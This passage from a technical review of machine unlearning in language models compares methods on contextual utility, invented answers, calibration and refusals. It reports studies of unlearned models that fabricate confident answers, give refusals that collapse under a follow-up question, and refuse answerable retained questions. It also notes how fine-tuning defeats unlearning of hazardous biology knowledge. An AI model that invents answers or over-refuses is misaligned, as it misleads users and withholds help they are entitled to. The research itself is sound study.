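Peng and colleagues tested six methods on TOFU: gradient ascent, GradDiff, NPO, DPO, RMU and UNDIAL, which trains the model towards altered versions of its own predictions. They used two models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2B-IT, a small chat model from Google. The forget set covered 5% of the authors in TOFU, and they trained for up to 20 epochs instead of the usual five so that every method had time to converge.

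The model answered each question about the removed authors twice, once with the question alone and once after a passage containing the answer. In the main test, the passage was the dataset's own answer, so the model only had to copy or reword a sentence or two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged whether each reply gave the same essential facts as the reference answer, and it agreed with a human on 97.5% of the 120 replies checked.

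The table gives the share of correct answers. It includes PDU and SimNPO, which the researchers added later for Gemma, and leaves out gradient ascent, which reduced utility almost to zero.

| Model and method | Utility | Correct without passage | Correct with passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, RMU | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma, PDU | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma, GradDiff | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
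| Gemma, DPO | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Gemma, NPO | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Gemma, SimNPO | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| Gemma, UNDIAL | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.82 |
| Qwen, RMU | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.97 |

The percentage losses in the paper imply that both models scored about 0.97 with the passage before unlearning. On Gemma, RMU had the best utility of any method but answered no questions correctly, even when the prompt contained the answer. NPO's utility was three points lower, but it answered 81% of them. On Qwen, RMU and UNDIAL differed by one point on utility and by 92 points with the passage. TOFU's utility average doesn't measure this ability, because its questions come without passages and aren't about the removed authors.

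The models failed in different ways. When asked how an author brings his native Kuwait into his French writings, the RMU model repeated "den", the DPO model wrote only "patrie", and the NPO model began sensibly but ended with "the quality of his Gulf-Fieber". Only the UNDIAL model answered correctly. Given another passage in which Hina Ameen grew up in Karachi, the NPO model replied that she grew up in Tokyo. This is probably worse for a user than gibberish, because nothing in the reply shows that it contradicts the passage.

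The paper concludes that all the methods significantly reduce contextual utility, but UNDIAL barely lowered Qwen's contextual utility by the judge's scores. Gemma's losses also appeared when the forget set was 1% or 10% of the authors.

These scores reflect both reading and leftover memory. Without any passage, Gemma still answered 39% of the questions after UNDIAL and 19% after NPO. If each model could also answer those questions with the passage, then the passage helped the UNDIAL model with 43 of the remaining 61 percentage points (70%) and the NPO model with 62 of the remaining 81 (77%). By this estimate, NPO harmed Gemma's reading slightly less than UNDIAL did, although their raw scores are almost equal. On Qwen, the same calculation gives 95% for UNDIAL and 81% for NPO.

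### Why suppressing an answer also blocks copying it

To answer from a passage, a model must assign high probability to words in it. Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of those words after the question. Peng and colleagues argue that the suppression persists when the passage is present, because the same weights produce the answer in both cases. The usual retain loss doesn't prevent this, since it covers other authors and has no examples in which forgotten text appears as evidence.

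RMU scrambles the activations for forget-set text before they reach the later layers. The passage in the prompt is forget-set text, so those layers receive little they could copy. Dang and colleagues showed that a single forget-token in an otherwise harmless question can disrupt the model's answer, and the passage contains many such tokens.

UNDIAL, from Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *UNDIAL*, avoids an open-ended penalty. For each token y in a forget text, it takes the original model's logits z, subtracts a constant γ from the logit of y alone, and turns the result into a target distribution:

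$$p^{\text{target}} = \mathrm{softmax}(z - \gamma\, e_y)$$

Here e_y is a vector with a one in the position for y and zeros elsewhere. Training then minimizes the ordinary cross-entropy between the model's output and this target. The gradient with respect to the logit of token i is p_i − p_i^target. It reaches zero when the model matches the target, whereas gradient ascent has no such stopping point.

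An example with invented logits shows why unlearning might leave a model able to read an answer from a passage even when it can no longer recall it. Suppose the right word is "Karachi" and its only serious rival has a logit of 12. "Karachi" has a logit of 14 without the passage and 20 with it, because the model can see the word there. Suppose also that unlearning lowers the logit of "Karachi" by the same amount in both cases.

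| Model | Probability of "Karachi", question alone | Probability of "Karachi", with passage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88% | 99.97% |
| After a fixed cut of 3 | 27% | 99.3% |
| After a penalty has lowered the logit by 12 | 0.005% | 1.8% |

With the small cut, the model picks the rival word when it relies on memory but still picks the right word when the passage supports it. The large cut makes it pick the rival word in both cases. In a real model, the suppression probably carries over only partly when the passage supplies the answer, which would explain why the model trained with NPO still answered most of the questions.

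Subtracting a fixed amount from a token's logit can also remove too little. If the original model gives a memorised token 99% of the probability, subtracting 3 still leaves it with 83%, while subtracting 10 leaves it with less than 0.5%. This may be one reason UNDIAL left so many answers in memory, though the result depends on the value of γ.

Dong and colleagues designed UNDIAL to be stable, and their own results suggest that it is. They unlearned memorised passages from a small GPT-Neo model (125 million parameters) and scored its writing with MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles human text. The original model scored 0.718. At mild settings, UNDIAL and NPO scored about the same (0.674 and 0.685). At a stronger setting, NPO fell to 0.026. UNDIAL fell to 0.450 when its strength setting, γ, rose from 3 to 10, but only to 0.437 when γ rose to 30.

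Peng and colleagues attribute UNDIAL's better contextual utility to its relabelling of the forget set. Their TOFU results are weak evidence for this because UNDIAL also caused less forgetting. SimNPO, which does penalise the forgotten answers, preserved even more contextual utility on Gemma and also caused only weak forgetting.

A second dataset, PISTOL, allows a fairer comparison. It consists of invented sales contracts between companies, and the task was to forget the contracts between one pair of companies. For one such pair, the model answered no questions from memory after unlearning with any of the three methods tested. When the prompt included the passage, it answered 90% of the questions after UNDIAL, 75% after NPO and none after RMU. Every judge score on PISTOL is a multiple of 0.05, so each test probably had about 20 questions, and the gap between UNDIAL and NPO would then be three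 questions. For another pair the gap was wider (95% and 65%), but the UNDIAL model could still answer 10% of the questions from memory. Relabelling probably helps, but weaker forgetting may account for part of its advantage on TOFU.

### Training the model to keep reading

The remedy that Peng and colleagues propose is to add a third term to the two-part objective:

$$\ell_f + \lambda\,\ell_r + \lambda_c\,\mathbb{E}_{(q,c)\sim D_f^{\text{ctx}}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q,c)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid q,c)\big)\Big]$$

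D_f^ctx contains the forget-set questions, each paired with a passage that answers it. The new term is low when the unlearned model responds to these prompts as the original did. This form of the divergence heavily penalizes the unlearned model for giving high probability to junk tokens that the original model gave almost none. For example, if the unlearned model gives a token 99% probability and the original gave it one in ten million, that token alone adds about 16 to the term.

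For the Kuwait question, the forget loss is computed on the question alone, followed by the true answer that the author recalls Kuwait through elements of Middle Eastern culture and his experiences growing up in Kuwait City. Training on this loss makes that answer less likely. The context term uses a different prompt, which contains an instruction to answer from the given context, the same sentence as the context, and then the question. Given this prompt, a frozen copy of the original model generates the reply that he uses those elements "by way of cultural references and personal anecdotes". At each position in the reply, the context term pulls the unlearned model's token probabilities towards those of the frozen copy. Together, the two terms train the model to be less likely to give the answer from the question alone, while still using it when the prompt includes the passage.

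The frozen copy still remembers the author, so some of what it remembers could leak into its replies and from there into the unlearned model. Direct questions are the check for this, and most of the scores hardly moved:

| Model and method | Without passage, before → after | With passage, before → after | Utility, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, NPO | 0.19 → 0.25 | 0.81 → 0.98 | 0.57 → 0.57 |
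| Gemma, RMU | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.60 → 0.57 |
| Gemma, UNDIAL | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.82 → 0.98 | 0.54 → 0.55 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.14 → 0.20 | 0.84 → 0.95 | 0.60 → 0.61 |
| Qwen, RMU | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.05 → 0.97 | 0.59 → 0.57 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.97 → 0.98 | 0.60 → 0.61 |

"Before" and "after" mean without and with the context term. Adding the term raised RMU's score by almost the full range and lowered its utility by two or three points. On Gemma, it raised GradDiff's score from zero to 0.95 and PDU's from zero to 0.98, and the models trained with these methods still answered nothing from memory.

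The paper reports that forgetting fell by about two points on average, but nearly all of the drop came from NPO, which lost six points on both models. That was the largest loss the researchers allowed when they chose λ_c from six candidate values. They report that the results change little across those values, and that the original model's predictions can be computed once and stored, so the extra computation is modest.

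The near-perfect scores call for some caution because the context term trains the model on the same forget-set questions and passages that the main test uses. A model could do well by learning those particular replies. It would be useful to train on passages about some of the forgotten authors and test on the others.

### Paraphrased, noisy and conflicting passages

Peng and colleagues reworded one passage, then replaced it with a version that required a little reasoning, because the model had to assemble an author's full name from his given name, middle name and surname. The RMU model with the context term answered correctly both times, while the plain RMU model wrote nonsense. They report this for only one question, so it is more an illustration than a test.

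The larger tests used Gemma and the whole forget set. For the noisy passages, GPT-4o-mini wrote a paragraph around each answer, often with invented details. One paragraph describes Hina Ameen's work on sediments and a book about the Earth's layers without ever stating that she writes about geology. For the conflicting passages, the prompt contained the true answer and one or more false ones.

| Passage | NPO, before → after | RMU, before → after | UNDIAL, before → after |
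|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | 0.81 → 0.98 | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.98 |
| Noisy paragraph | 0.75 → 0.85 | 0.01 → 0.61 | 0.70 → 0.87 |
| One false answer added | 0.58 → 0.65 | 0.01 → 0.65 | 0.60 → 0.85 |
| Five false answers added | 0.58 → 0.62 | 0.01 → 0.35 | 0.60 → 0.82 |

The noisy paragraphs are the best evidence that the context term teaches the model something more general than a set of replies, because the model hadn't trained on them. They also show the term's limits, as RMU with the context term fell from 0.99 to 0.61, a much bigger drop than for the other two methods. Some of the paragraphs may be too vague to answer from, and the table for this test has no score for the original model that would help check this.

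Scores on the conflicting passages are harder to interpret. If a prompt makes two incompatible statements about an invented author, a model that has truly forgotten the author can't tell which is true. Unless the wording or order gives the answer away, it should be right about half the time, or about 17% of the time with five false statements alongside the true one. UNDIAL with the context term scored 0.82 even with five false statements. It also left more answers in memory than any other method, so part of its score may be recall. A high score could therefore reflect good use of the prompt or poor forgetting, and separating the two would require a retrained reference model.

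### Retrieval systems, long documents and larger models

Many companies connect a model to a search tool that adds documents to the prompt. Contextual utility would matter most in this setting, but the evidence is poor. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing it in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*. They applied GradDiff, NPO and gradient ascent with a KL retain loss to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, using TOFU's 5% forget set. They then gave the models a memory store, whose records the software adds to the prompt, and a search tool for a fixed collection of author profiles. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by word overlap with the reference answer.

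With the memory store, the average score on retained authors rose from 44.5 to 62.6 for Llama and from 25.3 to 51.0 for Qwen. On forgotten authors, it rose only from 39.5 to 40.9 for Llama and from 19.9 to 26.5 for Qwen. This looks like a loss of contextual utility, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of what the stores contained. The text describes a search collection with records for all 200 authors, but according to a figure caption, neither store had records of the forgotten ones. If the caption is right, even an undamaged model would have gained little on those authors.

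The search tool lowered scores on both sets, and the average for retained authors fell from 34.9 to 17.3. The unlearned versions of Qwen gave empty answers to between 24% and 58% of questions. Lin and colleagues suggest that the altered weights may conflict with what the search returns. However, they didn't test the original models with the tools, so unlearning may not be the cause. Models fine-tuned on TOFU's short answers might handle a search tool badly even without unlearning.

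There seem to be no tests with long documents or larger models. The passages in Peng and colleagues' experiments are at most a paragraph long, and their larger model has eight billion parameters. They leave long retrieved texts, multiple documents, conversations with many turns and larger models to future work. A model unlearned with RMU might have more trouble using a whole chapter than a single sentence, because the chapter contains far more of the kind of text that RMU scrambles.

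### Should the model be able to use it?

The supplied text discussed so far has been harmless, and Peng and colleagues limit their case to what they call "benign but protected" content. A developer who removes knowledge about weapons may want the model to be unable to use that knowledge even when a prompt supplies it. If someone can paste in a paper on enhancing a virus and have the model explain it, removing the paper's content from the weights protects less against misuse than it seemed to.

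Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that even perfect unlearning can't stop a model from using forgotten information that a prompt supplies. In their example, a model's knowledge of tigers has been removed, but it keeps its knowledge of cats, stripes and size, which it needs for other animals. A user can define a tiger as a big striped cat, and the model can then reason about tigers again. Removing the concept of stripes as well would damage the model's knowledge of zebras. A retrained model has the same weakness, so a developer who wants to prevent a model from helping with a subject must also filter prompts and replies. The argument is conceptual, with no experiments, and explicitly excludes unlearning for privacy.

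O'Brien and colleagues treat the loss of contextual utility as a defence. They applied circuit breaking to their filtered models. This method turns the activations for hazardous text away from their original direction. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models could answer the biology questions without circuit breaking but often could not with it. Peng and colleagues would count the same result as damage. The two groups broadly agree about what happens to the model but have different users in mind.

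The protection is limited, because every defence failed when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on hazardous biology and then supplied the abstract. Someone who can download and retrain the model can therefore get past it. They also point out that the model gives limited help, since anyone who can find the text with a search tool could read it without the model. This argument is convincing when the passage already states the answer, as it does in both groups' main tests, but less so when the model could combine several papers with its own knowledge or explain why a procedure had failed. Neither group measured that kind of help, so a high contextual score is weak evidence of how useful a model would be to an attacker.

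If a company keeps a model's weights private, it can control access to dual-use knowledge more precisely. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training a model without this knowledge and giving only trusted users, such as virologists, a database of it to use with the model. This only works if the model can still understand the material. If unlearning damages that ability in the weights, every user is affected, including the trusted ones.

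Copyright is a separate concern, because a model can copy a supplied text word for word. In *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested ways to limit this on ordinary chat models with news articles in the prompt. One method, MemFree, checks each new token and rejects it if it would complete a run of words from a blocked text. It lowered a small Llama 2 model's score on questions about the blocked articles from 53.9 to 47.3, so the model could still use the articles to answer most of the questions it could before. The model's MMLU score didn't change. MemFree didn't stop all copying, because a changed space or misspelling was enough to get past it.

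Wei and colleagues also had models summarise book chapters, which is close to the case of the licensed novel. They left books out of their unlearning experiments because the chapter has to be in the prompt, so they could not tell whether a model had copied text from the prompt or remembered it. This is less of a problem when testing whether a model can use a chapter it is given, since that test requires the chapter to be in the prompt.

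Whether a contextual score of zero is a success or a failure therefore depends on why the developer removed the material. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines a removal request to include a policy on whether the material may return with authorisation. A policy for the woman's tax return would let the model read what she pastes in. A policy for instructions on making a virus more contagious might forbid any use, and the developer would then need filters as well as unlearning.

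## Calibration, invented answers and saying "I don't know"

When a user asks about a forgotten fact without supplying it in the prompt, an unlearned model can invent an answer, write gibberish or say that it doesn't know. Most tests of forgetting, such as the entailment score that Fan and colleagues used, don't distinguish between these responses. They also don't measure the model's confidence, even though a wrong answer does more harm when the model seems sure of it.

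### Two models with the same accuracy

A model has good calibration when its confidence matches how often it is right. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on training models to state their confidence, writes the condition as

$$\Pr(\text{correct}\mid\text{confidence}=p)=p$$

Of the answers that such a model gives with 80% confidence, 80% are correct. Researchers usually measure the mismatch with expected calibration error (ECE). They sort a model's N answers into bins B₁ to B_M by confidence and compute

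$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where acc(B_m) is the share of correct answers in a bin and conf(B_m) is the average confidence there. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) defines ECE without bins, as an average over all levels of confidence, but notes that this is hard to compute exactly.

Suppose two unlearned models both get 25% of four-option questions right. One has 25% confidence in every answer, and the other has 95%.

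| Measure | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25% | 25% |
| Confidence in each answer | 25% | 95% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.70 |
| Brier score | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All of each model's answers fall into one bin, so ECE is the gap between the model's accuracy and its confidence. A program that showed users only answers with at least 80% confidence would block every answer from the first model and show every answer from the second, three quarters of which would be wrong.

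The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and correctness (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. AUROC is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. Neither model does better than chance on AUROC, because neither is more confident when it is right. So although the first model has a perfect ECE, its confidence doesn't help identify its correct answers.

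The result also depends on how a study measures confidence. In the earlier invented example of junk tokens, the letter B had 0.0006% of the probability over the whole vocabulary after unlearning, but 64% of the probability shared among the four letters. A study could report either figure as the model's confidence.

Papers also define "hallucination" differently. *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for fluent, plausible text that is false, unsupported or made up. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) uses it for incoherent text and puts plausible falsehoods in a separate category. Hallucination rates from different papers may therefore measure quite different things.

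Abstention means declining to answer for lack of knowledge, unlike refusing a harmful request, where the model may know the answer. When a model should abstain depends on what that particular model knows. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) has the model answer each training question several times and uses the number of correct answers to set how strongly the model is trained to give the reference answer. On questions where it knows too little, the model learns to write a special "don't know" token.

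### Refusals that don't survive a second question

*Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of whether unlearned models acknowledge what they have lost. It defines honest unlearning as preserving the model's usefulness and honesty on retained knowledge. On the forget set, the model must really have lost the knowledge, acknowledge this, and keep acknowledging it when asked again. A reply is dishonest if it confidently reproduces the forgotten fact or makes up a substitute. The model is also dishonest if it declines at first and then answers a reworded or follow-up question.

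The study removed biosecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B with nine methods. Five were divergence-based (GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, and versions of gradient ascent and NPO that use the SAM technique described earlier), and one, IDK+AP, was refusal-based. The study groups the other three, RMU, BLUR and ME+GD, as methods that randomise the model's features. BLUR changes how RMU balances forgetting and retention. ME+GD trains the model to spread its probability evenly over tokens on the forget set, so it acts more on the output than on the activations.

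The models then answered 1,200 written questions from WMDP, both with and without an instruction to decline if unsure. Software detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "I don't know". Gu and colleagues compared its results with GPT-4.1-mini's on 4,000 replies. The software found 91% of the replies that GPT-4.1-mini classed as refusals, and GPT-4.1-mini classed 88% of the replies the software flagged as refusals. Models trained with RMU, related methods or the divergence-based methods seldom refused, even with the instruction.

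Whenever a model declined to answer, the researchers asked, "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" They counted a "Yes" or another refusal as maintaining the original refusal. They also tested RMU followed by refusal training (RMU+IDK) and RMU followed by their own method (RMU+ReVa).

| Model | Refuses at first | Refuses both times | Share of refusals that hold |
|---|---|---|---|
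| Original | 1.85% | 1.53% | 83% |
| RMU | 1.36% | 0.19% | 14% |
| BLUR | 8.76% | 6.64% | 76% |
| ME+GD | 3.58% | 3.10% | 87% |
| RMU+IDK | 63.41% | 26.17% | 41% |
| RMU+ReVa | 60.86% | 45.42% | 75% |
| BLUR+ReVa | 64.31% | 63.00% | 98% |

RMU removed most of the knowledge but made the model no more likely to answer that it didn't know. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its heart risks, the RMU model made up a description of the drug, and the NPO model repeated meaningless tokens.

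Refusal training after RMU produced many refusals, but fewer than half survived one mild follow-up. Gu and colleagues call such refusals shallow, because the model seems to have learned a link between certain wordings and the phrase "I don't know". IDK+AP without RMU has a more basic problem, since the knowledge is still there. On a second model, accuracy on the hazardous questions was 70.7% after IDK+AP, compared with 71.1% before. (The paper calls this model Llama-3-8B in one place and Qwen3-8B in another, but its original MMLU score of 63.8% fits Llama.)

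MMLU also missed some of IDK+AP's damage. On Zephyr, IDK+AP lowered the MMLU score only from 58.5% to 57.5%, but it lowered the score for following instructions on common-sense questions from 99% to 27%. The instruction-following score stayed at 100% on the second model, so the damage doesn't depend on the method alone.

One weakness of the comparison between RMU+IDK and RMU+ReVa is that the refusals Gu and colleagues wrote for IDK training were mostly about safety, such as a statement that the model can't provide information about biological weapons. A model trained on these hasn't claimed ignorance, so it could reasonably answer "No" when asked whether it is sure that it doesn't know. ReVa, by contrast, starts from admissions of ignorance.

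The follow-up also favours models that tend to answer "Yes". In another test, Gu and colleagues asked each model whether its own answers to common-sense questions were reasonable. BLUR+ReVa answered yes 95% of the time, RMU+ReVa 91% and RMU+IDK 83%. The models ranked in the same order for how often they maintained their refusals, so some of ReVa's advantage may come from a general tendency to answer "Yes".

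### Choosing "I don't know" for the wrong reason

Gu and colleagues also added a fifth option, "I don't know", to the multiple-choice questions. Models unlearned with divergence-based methods often chose it, which looks like good calibration. To check, they kept the option in fifth place but replaced its text with "I like the weather in California." A model that had chosen the option for its meaning should then stop choosing it.

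The NPO version of the second model chose "I don't know" 71.0% of the time and the irrelevant remark about the weather 71.1% of the time. For SimNPO, both rates were 57.2%. The original model chose "I don't know" 12.1% of the time and the weather remark 2.4% of the time, so its choices did depend on the text.

NPO+SAM's rate of 57.14%, with a standard deviation of 49.49 points across question layouts, suggests an explanation. A model would get exactly these figures if it always picked the last option in four of the seven layouts and never in the other three. Four of the layouts label the options with capital letters A to E, while the others use small letters or words such as "alpha". The model was probably just choosing the token "E", much as RMU's gibberish depended on the capital C in "Challenger".

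When the researchers shuffled the extra option among the five positions, the rates fell to about the 20% expected from guessing:

| Model | Chooses "I don't know" | Chooses the irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.9% | 3.7% |
| IDK+AP | 22.4% | 19.6% |
| RMU | 18.3% | 15.5% |
| SimNPO | 20.8% | 19.9% |
| GradDiff | 19.7% | 17.9% |
| NPO | 19.2% | 17.7% |

A model with a fixed preference for one letter would produce this result, since the extra option is labelled E a fifth of the time. RMU and IDK+AP don't do much better than the divergence-based methods. A retrained reference model might answer a virology question incorrectly, but there would be no reason for it to choose a remark about Californian weather, so these choices are a side effect of unlearning even on the forget set.

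### Why the first token is so certain

To explain the preference, Gu and colleagues measured the entropy of the first token's probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which shows how spread out they are. Entropy was very low after gradient ascent and NPO. A few rare or irrelevant tokens had logits far above the rest, while the logits of the original and RMU models were more even. The gradient ascent and NPO models thus resemble the second model in the worked example, except that the token they give high probability may not be an answer at all.

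The paper's theoretical explanation is wrong for NPO. An appendix says that NPO's loss grows without limit as the forgotten answer becomes less likely. But in the formula printed beside this statement, the loss goes to zero as the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one goes to zero.

The softmax gradient described earlier offers a better explanation. Each unlearning step adds the most probability to the likeliest alternative to the forgotten token. If the right token starts at 97%, the first steps make the model less confident. Further steps move nearly all the probability to that alternative, and the model becomes confident in a wrong answer.

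This would also explain an apparently opposite result. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) used gradient ascent on easy science questions to make models less confident. They kept the learning rate low and stopped early, and found that gradient ascent raised uncertainty more than gentler unlearning methods did. They used the uncertain examples to train a probe, a small classifier that estimates from a model's activations how likely its answer is to be right, and then applied the probe to the original model. Neither group followed one model from the uncertain stage to the overconfident one, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

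### ReVa

ReVa (refusal-vector alignment) starts with a model already unlearned with RMU. Gu and colleagues asked this model 20 questions that nobody could answer, such as how many neurons there are in the brain of a particular John Smith, born in Springfield on a given date. They told it to admit ignorance and recorded its activations at the last token before the reply. Averaging these activations over the 20 questions gives a direction r for each layer, which represents the model's state when it is about to say that it doesn't know.

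A short round of training then uses RMU's forget loss with r in place of the random direction:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\,\lVert M_\theta(x)-c\,r\rVert^2$$

A retain loss on Wikitext protects the model's behaviour on other text, as in RMU. Forget texts now push the model towards a state it normally enters before declining to answer, so the later layers receive activations they can turn into a sensible sentence.

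After ReVa, Zephyr scored 30.6% on the hazardous biology questions and 57.6% on MMLU. It answered 1,592 general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 1,591 before unlearning, so the refusals hardly spread to those questions. IDK+AP reduced the number to 1,502. ReVa took six minutes of training, compared with three and a half hours for IDK+AP.

ReVa only works on top of another method. Without RMU first, the model refused about 2% of the questions and kept all its hazardous knowledge. When Gu and colleagues asked reworded follow-up questions over five rounds, the refusal rate fell steadily from 64% to 25%. They ran this five-round test only on ReVa, so it doesn't show whether refusal training would have done worse. Although the model learned to decline in written answers, it chose "I don't know" in only 7% of multiple-choice questions, about as often as after RMU alone.

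### Inventing, producing gibberish or declining

An invented answer is more misleading than gibberish or a clear refusal because it reads well and gives no sign that it is wrong. Users who get gibberish can see that something is wrong, and users who get a clear refusal know to look elsewhere.

Invented answers can do practical damage. Spracklen and colleagues study code-writing models that recommend software packages that don't exist. An attacker can publish a harmful package under the invented name and wait for someone to install it, whereas a string of repeated tokens would just cause an error.

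Invented answers are a side effect of unlearning when they appear on retained questions. On the forget set they are undesirable but not a side effect, since the retrained TOFU model invented answers too. *MLLMEraser* (2025) gives an example on a retained question, from a model that handles images and text. Before unlearning, the model correctly answered that a certain person lived in Munich. This fact was not meant to be forgotten, but the answer changed to Zurich after unlearning with GradDiff and to Malmö after NPO. After gradient ascent, the model repeated "adderiterion".

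Some methods deliberately train the model to give false answers. In *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this also leads to hallucination on unrelated subjects. They removed knowledge of public figures from two chat models and then ran HaluEval, a hallucination test. The table gives the share of HaluEval items without hallucination. CFT fine-tunes the model on false passages, and AltPO trains it to prefer alternative answers.

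| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.8% | 81.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 65.7% | 77.2% |
| NPO | 66.2% | 79.5% |
| Refusal training | 85.1% | 76.4% |
| DPO with refusals | 91.8% | 71.5% |
| DPO with false answers | 44.9% | 33.5% |
| CFT | 38.2% | 70.6% |
| AltPO | 45.4% | 56.6% |

The three methods that train on false answers did the most harm, though on Mistral CFT was only slightly worse than DPO with refusals. This harm would probably not have shown up in MMLU scores. In one of the CFT runs on Llama, MMLU accuracy was 63.4%, close to the 65.1% that Doshi and Stickland measured before unlearning.

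Refusal training seems to reduce hallucination on Llama, but Ye and colleagues suspect that the model was declining too often and that this improved its HaluEval score. On Mistral, refusal training made the score worse.

Contradictions in the false training data are another problem. One passage may say that Stephen King was born in Beijing and another that he was born in London. When Ye and colleagues built one consistent false biography for each person, the model forgot more and retained about as much. Its accuracy on forget-set questions fell from 49% to 38%. They don't report HaluEval scores for this version, so consistency may improve forgetting without making the model more truthful.

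Unlearning can also reduce invented answers when it targets them directly. Spracklen and colleagues trained models to suppress only the tokens of invented package names, while reinforcing real names and limiting changes to the surrounding code. Invented packages became 88% less common, with little or no loss in coding test scores.

### Attention shifting

Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, tried to remove facts without leaving the model to fill the gap. Their method works on attention, the part of a language model that sets how much weight each earlier token gets when the model processes the current one. Names and other content words carry most of the facts, so the method moves attention away from them. If a_ij is the weight that token i places on token j, the new target is

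$$\hat a_{ij}=\frac{a_{ij}\,(1-\lambda m_j)}{\sum_k a_{ik}\,(1-\lambda m_k)}$$

where m_j is 1 for important tokens and 0 for others, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. (This λ has nothing to do with the weight on the retain loss.) On TOFU, the researchers treat nouns, verbs and names as important. They train small adapters so that the model's attention matches this target on the forget set, and they strengthen attention to important words on retained text.

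Attention shifting was used to remove 100 questions about five TOFU authors from Llama-2-7B. GPT-4 judged the answers and found no reproduced facts and no hallucinations. When the questions were reworded or slightly corrupted, the hallucination rate was 5% to 7%. Accuracy rose by six points on other invented authors and fell by three on general knowledge. When asked where Evelyn Desmet was born, which was Brussels, the model with shifted attention wrote "Nobody knows," while a model trained with a rival method, ULD, answered London.

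These results look so clean partly because of what the judge checked. It marked whether a reply revealed the original fact and whether it added something plausible but wrong, so a meaningless reply passes both checks. The method's other printed answers include "blank." and "nobody.", and one question about a birth date got garbled text. "Nobody knows" isn't an accurate admission of ignorance either, because it makes a claim about what everyone else knows. The words "nobody" and "everybody" also appear in the broken answers of rival methods, so they may come from the shared set-up. The experiment shows that the model stopped making claims about these authors, but gives little evidence that it learned to decline to answer.

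The results also depended heavily on suppression strength, with a hallucination rate of 62% at λ = 0.2, 48% at 0.8 and zero only at 0.99. The formula helps explain why. If important tokens start with 80% of the attention, they still have 44% of it at λ = 0.8, and about 4% at 0.99. Weaker settings obscure the fact but leave enough context for the model to guess. A developer who only partly suppresses a fact to limit damage may therefore get more invented answers.

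Tan and colleagues accept that their model behaves less like a retrained model than ULD's does. It scored 0.17 on the usual measure of that resemblance, compared with 0.89 for ULD. They argue that a model that declines to answer or stays silent is safer than one that faithfully copies a retrained model's guessing.

### Refusals that spread

Refusals are a side effect when the model could have answered the question. *Unlearning That Lasts* measured this for JensUn, the method that teaches the model to answer "No idea". The researchers asked 400 retain questions on subjects close to the forgotten ones, each in ten wordings. The model declined 3.4% of the time, and another 0.8% of its replies were broken repetitions of a refusal. The combined rate of 4.2% varied widely by subject, from 0.5% for space missions to 9.0% for questions close to the Cod Wars.

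Refusals also depended on wording. About 12% of the questions were refused in at least one of their ten versions, nearly three times the overall refusal rate, so testing only one wording of each question would miss many of them. The model had trained on these questions as retain examples, and it might refuse neighbouring questions outside the training set more often.

Ye and colleagues found a larger loss. Refusal training lowered Llama's accuracy on the retain set from 92% to 74%, and DPO with refusals lowered it to 69%. They report that most of the damage was to questions in the ordinary question-and-answer format, which the refusal examples also used. Gradient ascent, which doesn't teach refusals, lowered accuracy to 79%.

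A model can refuse too often even when each refusal looks reasonable. Suppose it receives 1,000 questions about a subject, 100 of which concern forgotten facts. If it declines 60% of those and 9% of the others, it gives 60 correct refusals and 81 mistaken ones. The refusal rate on the forget set is therefore hard to interpret without the rate on nearby retained questions.

*R-TOFU* compared flat refusals in reasoning models with refusals that follow from a written chain of reasoning. On the smallest forget set, the reasoned refusals had a higher average score (0.60 versus 0.48), and they preserved the model's ability to produce well-structured output.

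### Few direct measurements of calibration

No published work seems to have compared ECE on retained questions before and after unlearning. In the closest work, *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) used calibration to study whether a forgotten fact could still be worked out from related facts. They asked models about statements from a large database, with "Yes", "No" and "Unknown" as possible answers, and used the probabilities of these answers as confidence.

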